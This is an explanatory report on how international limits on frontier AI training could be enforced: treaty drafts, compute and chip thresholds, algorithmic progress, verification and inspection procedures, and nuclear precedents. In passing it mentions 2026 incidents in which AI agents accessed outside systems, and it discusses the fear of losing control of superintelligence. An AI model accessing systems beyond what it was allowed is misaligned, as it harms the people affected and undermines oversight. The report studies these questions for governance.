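# International enforcement of limits on frontier AI development: mandates, sanctions and multinational forces

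## What limits on frontier AI are proposed and what enforcing them would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large models that write software, hold conversations and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their developers want to build more capable systems. Some researchers expect this to lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and argue that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control. Several of them have therefore drafted international agreements that would cap or halt the development of more capable systems. Any such agreement needs a way to deal with states that cheat or never sign. Over the past century, states have developed ways to respond to invasions and to nuclear and chemical weapons through inspections, sanctions,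 embargoes and, in extreme cases, multinational military forces. It is much less clear whether these measures could enforce a limit on software.

No binding international limit on frontier AI exists as of December 2026. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to begin discussing a common framework (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Officials are now debating limits because of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (models that act on their own through a computer) accessed outside systems. In September, executives of three leading AI companies briefed the UN Security Council (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

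### How a frontier model is made, and what a limit can attach to

A frontier model is a file containing hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run it. Developers produce the weights in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process a vast amount of text and other data, and an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's predictions. Training usually has a long first phase, called pre-training, followed by shorter rounds of post-training that fit the model to particular kinds of work. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

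An agreement could limit the computation used to train a model, the chips, research into training methods, or the use of the finished model. Most drafts start with training computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. More training computation tends to produce a more capable model, and a large training run needs hardware that outsiders can find and count. But computation is a rough proxy for capability, as most of the people who propose it admit.

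A limit on capability itself would more directly address what these limits are meant to control. OpenAI suggested one on 30 November 2026. According to the Anews report *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants the industry to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, and one of the measures would be perplexity, which tracks how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. An outside enforcer would need access to the model to measure perplexity, whereas anyone with access to the building can count chips before the run starts.

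Chips are a good target for limits because few firms can make them. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, described the supply chain in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026: TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only builder of the lithography machines this requires, and the American firm Nvidia supplies most of the designs. Research is much harder to restrict, but better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a cap on hardware alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. Rules on deployment, meaning the release and use of a finished model, are the most familiar kind of regulation, but they come too late for people who fear losing control of a system, because that concern begins as soon as the model's weights exist, whether or not it is released.

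### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants ASI development halted. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of its technical governance team, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty text with commentary on most of its clauses. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to take in every other state. Its main limits are these:

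| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Training | Above 10^22 FLOP, up to the ban | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Training | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping chips together in one cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared, monitored sites |

An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and they deliberately set the ban's threshold below the frontier to leave room for error. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by then between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the threshold.

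In the monitored band, the developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve the run in writing. Applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology would be exempt. Each state would have 120 days to locate its larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards.

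The chip limit would allow a hobbyist to run a cluster of 16 H100s. The cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second if it ran in a low-precision number format at half its theoretical speed. After 7.3 days, the hobbyist could therefore stray into the monitored band, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, but reaching the ban at 10^24 FLOP would take two years.

That margin lasts only as long as algorithms don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the 16-chip allowance would have to shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years to give the same assurance. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues think only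 thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do the AI research, which would make monitoring them feasible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which takes the MIRI draft as its model, deliberately leaves open exactly which research would be banned, and somebody will have to decide that before an inspector can report a breach.

The draft is global in scope because a partial halt would gain little time. The drafters estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. States that join would therefore keep their chips under supervision, while states that stay out would, by default, be unable to buy any. The draft provides for short-notice inspections where cheating is suspected. Against those who persist, an article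 on "Protective Actions" allows measures up to sabotage and military force.

A year later, the design's weakest assumption may be that existing models are safe to leave running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that such models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of ASI merely by being used. But in April 2026, as Miotti recounts in Persuasion, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. That is a different skill from designing a better AI, but a rule that lets existing models run and bans training bigger ones was easier to accept in 2025. Scher and colleagues warn in the draft's commentary that the longer capabilities advance before an agreement, the harder it gets to monitor what chips are doing. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that leaving chips in place shortens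 the breakout time, the time between deciding to break the limit and having the forbidden capability.

### Milder and older designs

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a conditional AI safety treaty. Above a compute threshold set by government testing bodies known as AI Safety Institutes, a developer would have to submit its model to audits during training. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computation their customers use. The treaty bans nothing in advance, but if the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make sure that development paused.

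The conditional treaty depends on tests that are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. MIRI's team starts from the same weakness but concludes that development should stop well short of danger, since nobody can reliably predict when training will produce a dangerous capability. The conditional treaty would restrict development far less if the danger turned out to be distant, and it could build on institutes that already test models. However, it is not obviously easier to enforce. Someone still has to find undeclared training runs and act when a government declines to pause its own national project. The treaty leaves ultimate responsibility for the second task with the states themselves.

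Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21 FLOP. This ban differs slightly from MIRI's because Miotti defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while MIRI's count starts from 16-bit operations. Under Miotti's treaty, states would report the location of their own large chip stocks, and would report anyone suspected of building highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. They would negotiate an enforcement agency later.

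Some people doubt that restriction is the right aim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces several of these ideas to the failed plans of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy, and asks whether states would ever accept the monitoring involved. It suggests that steering AI towards forms that favour defenders may be more feasible than capping it.

### Four things that "enforcement" can mean

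People in this debate use "enforcement" for at least four activities. A state that had signed the MIRI draft might, for instance, hide 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices. On the draft's assumptions about speed, those chips could exceed its 10^24 FLOP limit in under twelve days. That would clearly breach the agreement, though it would not produce a superintelligence.

*Verification* means using inspectors, satellites, informants and monitoring devices on chips to establish whether a computing cluster exists and what it is doing. It does not directly stop prohibited development, though the prospect of exposure may deter it.

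*Penalties* punish a breach with sanctions, visa bans and loss of trade. They can change a government's decisions only if it minds these losses. They also need time to work, and twelve days is not much time.

*Denial of inputs* would have kept the state from getting the chips. It includes export controls, embargoes and refusals to rent out computing power over the internet. It does little about hardware that a country already holds.

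*Physical prevention* stops the training run itself. The mildest method, envisaged in the MIRI draft, is to use chips that the draft's governing council could switch off remotely. Harsher methods are cutting the power, sabotage, seizure and bombing.

Which enforcement measures work will change as training gets cheaper. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. An enforcer must therefore keep people from acquiring capacity outside the system, detect any that is already outside it, and prevent escape from within. The paper defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the FLOP threshold at which a given policy stops working. For example, an export ban can work if a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips, but not if it takes 50.

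A state might also withdraw lawfully from an AI treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names START, the US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty of 1991, as perhaps the closest precedent, and START let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Once a state has withdrawn, the AI treaty's penalties no longer apply to it. Other countries can still refuse to sell it chips or turn to an authority that does not depend on the treaty.

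### The Security Council and its forces

The UN Security Council is the obvious candidate to enforce limits on frontier AI. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms. The other five, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent (the P5), and each can veto a decision. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can declare a situation a threat to international peace, impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and authorise force. Its sanctions would bind even a country that had never signed an AI treaty or had withdrawn from one.

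The UN has no army of its own, but two kinds of troops act in its name or with its permission. Peacekeepers, the "blue helmets", are national contingents under UN command. They normally deploy with the host government's consent and use force mainly to defend themselves and their mandate, the text that sets out who may act, for what purpose, by what means and for how long. An authorised multinational force, such as the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, has the Security Council's permission to fight but stays under national or coalition command. Shutting down a data centre against its government's will would fall to such a force. Peacekeepers could at most guard or monitor a site that the government had agreed to close.

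Miotti's 2023 draft AI treaty refers suspected violations to the Security Council but doesn't specify what measures the Council should take. The MIRI draft of November 2025 bypasses the Security Council and creates an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Its only initial members are the United States and China, so either can block a decision. Another version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, has a fifteen-member council with seats reserved for the Security Council's five permanent members. It decides most questions by simple majority, and none of the five has a veto.

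## How AI software differs from the physical weapons that arms control was built for

Whichever council ends up in charge would turn to methods that states developed to control physical weapons. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium (uranium with a raised share of the isotope 235, which sustains a chain reaction), take samples of a nerve agent and count missiles. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, doubt that this approach carries over to AI. They argue that arms control has mostly limited things that states can define and monitor, whereas AI may have its largest effects through the systems it changes, which leaves little to count. They are writing about AI's influence on nuclear and biological weapons, but a cap on AI itself has the same problem, except where it applies to chips, which inspectors can count.

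### Six points of comparison

| | Enriched uranium | Chemical agents | Missiles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making another copy | Months of enrichment | A new batch from precursors | A new missile from the factory | Minutes of data transfer |
| Visibility | Large plants, some underground | Small plants that resemble ordinary ones | Test flights and launchers | Large data centres, but invisible weights |
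| Civilian use | Reactor fuel | Many precursors and some agents | Space launch | Most of what a model does |
| Usual owner | States and licensed firms | States; firms hold precursors | States | Private companies |
| Dangerous threshold | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Falls as methods improve |
| Effect of destruction | Enrichment starts again | Production starts again | Production starts again | None, if another copy exists |

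AI software differs most from physical weapons in how easily it can be copied. A model with one trillion weights, at 8 bits each, fills 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second link running at full speed can transfer that in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The transfer would take twice as long with 16-bit weights and half as long with 4-bit weights. One terabyte is a realistic size, since *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives about that figure for the leading models that anyone can download. Peter Barnett belongs to the MIRI team behind the draft agreement. Producing enough highly enriched uranium for a second bomb takes nearly as much work as producing enough for the first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, puts the amount needed for one bomb at roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

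A large training run is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at their rated 700 watts each, before cooling. A finished model is easy to hide because it can run on far fewer chips. Sixteen H100s draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. The model's weights emit nothing, and once encrypted they look like any other file. Missiles are much easier to spot, since a new type needs test flights that other states can track. Chemical agents are the most similar to AI in this respect, because a small plant can make them and may look from outside like any other chemical works.

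Most dangerous technologies have some civilian use. Shaw and colleagues cite a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that this hinders restraint when outsiders struggle to tell civilian use from military use, and when the technology is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both problems. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 handles a similar problem by banning toxic chemicals according to purpose, so a factory may make chlorine to treat water but not to fill shells. That rule wouldn't work for a cap on AI training, because the cap's advocates fear a sufficiently capable model whatever its developer intends. A government that accepts the cap therefore gives up civilian products too, which is a bigger sacrifice than scrapping a missile.

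States own the world's nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, so a treaty binds the owner directly. Shaw and colleagues point out that private companies train the leading AI models, often before regulators understand what these models can do. An AI treaty would bind a government, which would then have to bind the company through its own law. The chemical industry offers a precedent, since its private firms already admit international inspectors. But a chemical firm loses little from a ban on nerve gas, while an AI company's business depends on the next model, and Barnett expects such companies to lobby hard against restraint.

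The uranium enrichment that a bomb needs depends on physics and has hardly changed since 1945, so negotiators can write that sort of number into a treaty and leave it there for decades. The American–Soviet INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and those distances meant the same thing when the treaty ended in 2019. A fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow more capable AI over time, because the computation needed for a given capability falls every year.

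The last difference is that AI software is harder to destroy, and its destruction is harder to verify. When inspectors burn a stock of nerve agent, anyone who wants to replace it needs precursors and a plant. The knowledge of how to make it survives, as it does with uranium and missiles, but that knowledge is not enough without materials and equipment. A surviving copy of a model's weights provides the whole capability to anyone with a few chips to run it on. Developers also create many copies during normal training, because they spread the weights over a lot of hardware and save snapshots. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. A developer that wanted to cheat could copy the weights from its own machines more easily than an outside thief could, and other states would have no reliable way to confirm that an honest developer had deleted everything.

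### How long a forbidden training run takes

Training takes much longer than copying. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 of them reach 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, in about three days. Sixteen of them, the most that the draft allows outside a monitored site, need about five years. Both estimates ignore breakdowns and assume that the model fits in the chips' memory. The earlier figure of two years for the same 16 chips assumes a faster, lower-precision number format and better use of the hardware.

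At the prices in the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100s cost a little over $300 million. Many governments and quite a few companies could afford the three-day route if somebody sold them the chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence, puts today's largest training runs above 10^26 FLOP, which would take the same 10,000 chips more than nine months. An enforcer would therefore have only days to catch a breach of the low limit but months to catch an attempt at frontier scale. If the violator had 100,000 chips, the enforcer would have about four weeks to catch the frontier-scale attempt.

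A cheat could also spread training across many sites. Under the MIRI draft, 625 separate clusters of 16 chips would each stay within the size limit but total 10,000 chips. Training this way is slower because the chips must keep exchanging updates over long-distance connections, but AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for it. Barnett suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to stop this. If not, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, but they would then have to track many more owners.

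### Why a fixed limit weakens every year

The computation needed for a given capability falls each year, which researchers call algorithmic progress or gains in algorithmic efficiency. If it falls threefold a year, the rate the MIRI drafters cite, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would require only about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

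If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year, it will be 27 times lower after three years, and work that now takes the 16-chip cluster five years will take 67 days. If it falls sixfold each year, it will be 216 times lower, and the cluster will need about eight days. The table shows some other rates that researchers consider possible.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time for 16 H100s, three years on, to match a 10^24 FLOP run of today |
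|---|---|
| No fall | 5 years |
| 2 times | 226 days |
| 3 times | 67 days |
| 6 times | 8 days |
| 10 times | 43 hours |
| 50 times | 21 minutes |

These estimates assume that the rate holds for three years, that the people running the cluster know the new methods, and that those methods work on small clusters. The last row is hard to take literally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also cites computing power per dollar as improving about 1.3 times a year, which would lower the price of a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents from $500,000 to under $230,000 over those three years.

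Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, has contributed to three different estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given level of AI performance falls. In 2024 he and others studied 231 language models and found that it halved every 8.4 months, or fell close to threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives that study's 95% interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, which for the 16 chips means between a week and ten months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate at sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledged that his number might easily change.

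Much of the uncertainty comes from limited data. Developers often don't disclose how much computation a model took, and the standard tests, called benchmarks, become too easy within a year or two. One method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least computation at each date, and measure how fast the requirement fell. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method at several levels, and a subjectively weighted average of the results gives about a 60-fold fall per year. The median across levels is only 16-fold, and the author's overall guess is 20-fold. With only a handful of models at each level, coincidences can produce absurd rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation, which works out to a 244-million-fold gain per year.

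Ho, Denain and colleagues use a statistical model instead. They put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that each AI model gets a capability score C, and assume that

C = k log F + b

where F is the training computation, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give a factor of about 6. But k is shaky. To measure it they needed models of different sizes built to the same recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 family by itself gives a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, which means no progress at all, to 50.

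The estimates also combine different kinds of progress. Epoch AI's Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, including text that a large model produces to teach a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Researchers usually don't count the teacher's own training, so progress looks faster than it would be for someone starting from nothing. But a state that cheated on a treaty could use existing models as teachers. Estimates also vary by subject. The forum post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* finds gains of about 2.5 to 3.5 times a year on general tests and more than 10 times a year on mathematics and coding.

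A 16-chip cluster may benefit less from these gains than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16, and its advantage grows with the size of the run. On this account, much of the measured progress comes from companies applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. This would make limits easier to enforce, but the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the 2025 paper extrapolates the comparison to 10^23.

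*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined the smallest models that reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among ten major developers, the computation needed for that score fell 50-fold in about two years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that companies may have found methods suited to huge clusters because they kept buying such clusters. Under a lasting limit on computation, researchers might look for methods that suit small clusters, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The limit would then encourage some of the research that weakens it. If an enforcer plans for a threefold fall in the computation needed and the fall is tenfold, it has 43 hours instead of the 67 days it expected.

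### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Despite this progress, frontier developers still need large numbers of chips. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training computation. The computation used to train the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over that period, while methods shared across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold. If these estimates are right, a developer without large numbers of chips can't lead the field, though it can follow some distance behind.

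*Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that governments can regulate AI, using nuclear non-proliferation as a template. States controlled access to weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and as a result 32 countries run nuclear power plants but only nine have the bomb. Training the most advanced AI takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and months of work, so CNAS wants similar controls on the hardware, from chip-making equipment to data centres, and on the finished model.

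The supply chain suits this plan. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate parts of it, and only a handful of suppliers make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Barnett notes that new ways of manufacturing semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. He thinks new chips are much easier to track than those that buyers already have.

Chips, however, are harder to control than uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel is 3–5% uranium-235 and can't make a bomb, so a country has to enrich it much further, and inspectors can look for that step. An H100 used to serve customers can be switched to training a forbidden model by changing the software. The number of chips also makes control harder. According to Epoch AI, shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom supplies to Google, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. The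 10,000 chips in the three-day run would be half a percent of what this one supplier shipped that quarter.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They argue that chips do not meet this condition because smugglers already move them in quantity, Chinese firms will eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They add that nuclear technology has one overriding strategic use, while AI has uses in nearly every industry. Even a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They prefer to build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization,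 which sets common standards for a technology that everybody has.

The two sides are partly arguing about different targets. Horowitz and Kahn have in mind a regime to stop consequential AI from spreading, and they are probably right about that regime, because the computation needed to build models below the frontier has fallen too fast. A cap targets the next and largest models, and access to chips still determines who can build those. Horowitz and Kahn do allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Most supporters of a cap already accept it.

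Their point about time is harder for supporters to answer. If chip-making spreads to more countries, it will no longer work as a control point. Barnett accepts this and wants governments to keep chip-making equipment out of places unlikely to comply with a future agreement. Horowitz and Kahn reply that export controls delay competitors but also give them a reason to find substitutes. Both sides could be right, in which case hardware would support enforcement for a limited but unknown number of years.

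### Open weights, and stopping use as well as training

Chip controls do little about models that already exist, many of which are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities higher, at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. Both gaps may be larger, since the forum analysis *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

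If those lags hold, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model in January could be free to download before the end of the year. The enforcer would then have to deal with everyone who kept a copy, rather than a few companies at known locations. Anyone with the weights would need only enough hardware to run the model, whereas someone with a published bomb design would still need uranium.

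Running a model takes little hardware. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The cluster of sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could hold a one-terabyte model, the size of today's leading open models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year, through competition, better hardware and better algorithms.

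The MIRI draft does not restrict such use, but Scher and colleagues say that if someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control use as well as training, with more invasive measures. Barnett says monitors could look for forbidden work on the chips, such as the design of biological weapons, or check that the chips run only approved models. Either approach would have to cover every cluster able to run the dangerous model, including very small ones, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Some reasoning models improve when they compute for longer. If a model were dangerous only when it ran for a very long time on a great many chips, monitoring would be easier, because running it that way might require a large data centre, which inspectors would already be watching.

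A model that can do AI research by itself would be especially hard to deal with. It may look less dangerous than one that can design a weapon, and companies have strong reasons to build it. Once built, it could find more efficient training methods without any forbidden training run, and each improvement would reduce the number of chips the next model needs. Rules that track human researchers would miss this work. Barnett considers both creating and releasing such a model almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks states could still recover from a failure in chip monitoring.

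## How a violation would be detected and formally established

States can recover from a failure in chip monitoring only if somebody notices it and convinces other governments. An intelligence service may conclude from a satellite photograph in an afternoon that a violation has occurred, but an official finding that other states will act on can take years. The nuclear inspection system has the longest record of detecting violations and formally establishing them.

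### The nuclear procedure and the case of Iran

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, each member without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring the material and taking samples. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that states designed this system to work between rivals as well as friends, and that a US–Chinese agreement on AI would have to do the same.

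Inspectors who find a problem tell the IAEA's Director General, who informs its Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states and normally decides by simple majority, and no member has a veto. It can order a state to correct a violation, and it reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council without having to prove that the state is building a bomb. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it may also report a state when the IAEA can't verify that all the nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

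In Iran's case, the path from exposure to UN sanctions took more than four years.

| Date | Step | Months since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | An exile group names undeclared sites at Natanz and Arak | 0 |
| February 2003 | The IAEA's Director General visits Natanz | 6 |
| November 2003 | An IAEA report sets out undeclared enrichment and plutonium work | 15 |
| September 2005 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions | 37 |
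| February 2006 | The Board votes 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council | 42 |
| July 2006 | The Council demands that Iran suspend enrichment | 47 |
| December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions on Iran | 52 |

A cluster that needs three days for a forbidden training run could have finished more than 500 of them in that time.

The inspectors caused only part of the delay. They needed 15 months to establish the main facts, partly because the rules Iran then followed required details of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz did not in itself break them. The IAEA therefore had to reconstruct years of undeclared work with uranium. Its swabs at Natanz picked up traces of highly enriched uranium, which Iran attributed to second-hand equipment from abroad. In 2005 the IAEA concluded that most of the evidence supported this explanation.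 An AI training run leaves no such residue in the building, and the computer's owner can edit its logs.

The MIRI draft avoids much of this investigation because it bans any undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. An inspector who finds 1,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse has proved a breach without knowing what the chips computed. But such a rule would have done little to shorten the other 37 months, when governments knew the main facts and disagreed about what to do. Britain, France and Germany held off on a referral while they negotiated, and in return Iran suspended enrichment for much of that period.

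A finding can come faster when the accused refuses entry. In February 1993, after receiving intelligence from member states, the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April. The Security Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

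The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker procedure for suspected sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, though it may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

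No state has requested such an inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, even when members suspected violations. After Syria joined in 2013, inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, but other members preferred years of consultations. When Britain accused Russia of the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, it asked international experts to analyse samples taken in England rather than demanding to see a Russian laboratory.

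The accuser bears most of the risk. It has to name a place and give its reasons, which may expose an informant. The accused then has several days to remove evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared, and it can retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites. Governments also have milder options, such as asking for an explanation. Because nobody has ever used the procedure, the first request would look like an extreme step.

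An AI agreement might avoid some of this. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would already work in every declared data centre, so one more visit would seem less hostile. The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state's territory, which suggests that the drafters expect states to use them.

### Could the accused block an inspection under the MIRI draft?

Scher and colleagues modelled their Article X on the chemical procedure but reversed its voting rule. A party with credible information about dangerous AI activity may request an inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The host state then has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from another party may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.

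An accused country that sits on the Council can therefore block an inspection, because Article X makes no exception for a member under suspicion. At first, this means the United States or China. If American agencies suspected a site in Sichuan, for example, China could stop the inspection. Either country could also block an inspection of an ally.

States outside the Council have no vote, but they could obstruct the choice of inspectors, because both the inspected party and the requesting party have to approve the team. The draft provides for lists of inspectors agreed in advance, which would help. But Article X, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not forbid a state from withdrawing its approval once it learns of an inspection.

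The draft partly makes up for the veto by having the United States and China each run its own verification effort and requiring the agreement's technical body to share everything it learns with both. A veto would keep inspectors out of a secret site, but it would not suppress the evidence that pointed to the site. The draft also lets a party take Protective Action on credible evidence without waiting for a Council finding, so a government that refused a visit might face sabotage instead.

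Negotiators could fix the voting rule by copying the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a council of two where the accused doesn't vote, the accuser's request would be enough to start an inspection, so each power could inspect up to 20 sites a year in the other's territory. The INF Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 20 short-notice inspections each per year for its first three years, but only at sites on an agreed list. Great powers are much warier of inspections that can take place anywhere. The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the Convention itself allows no refusal.

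Whether 20 inspections a year are enough depends on how reliable the tips are. If each tip independently had a 10% chance of being right, 20 inspections would have an 88% chance of finding at least one real site (1 − 0.9^20). If each tip had only a 1% chance of being right, that would fall to 18%.

Article XI of the draft covers concerns that one party first raises as a question to another. The state questioned must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long. They hope a fast procedure will persuade parties to wait for a ruling before they resort to force. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can go to the Council, which may decide that a violation took place and then call for sanctions, extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware.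 Neither article sets a deadline for the Council itself, and in the Iranian case government decisions took longer than the fact-finding.

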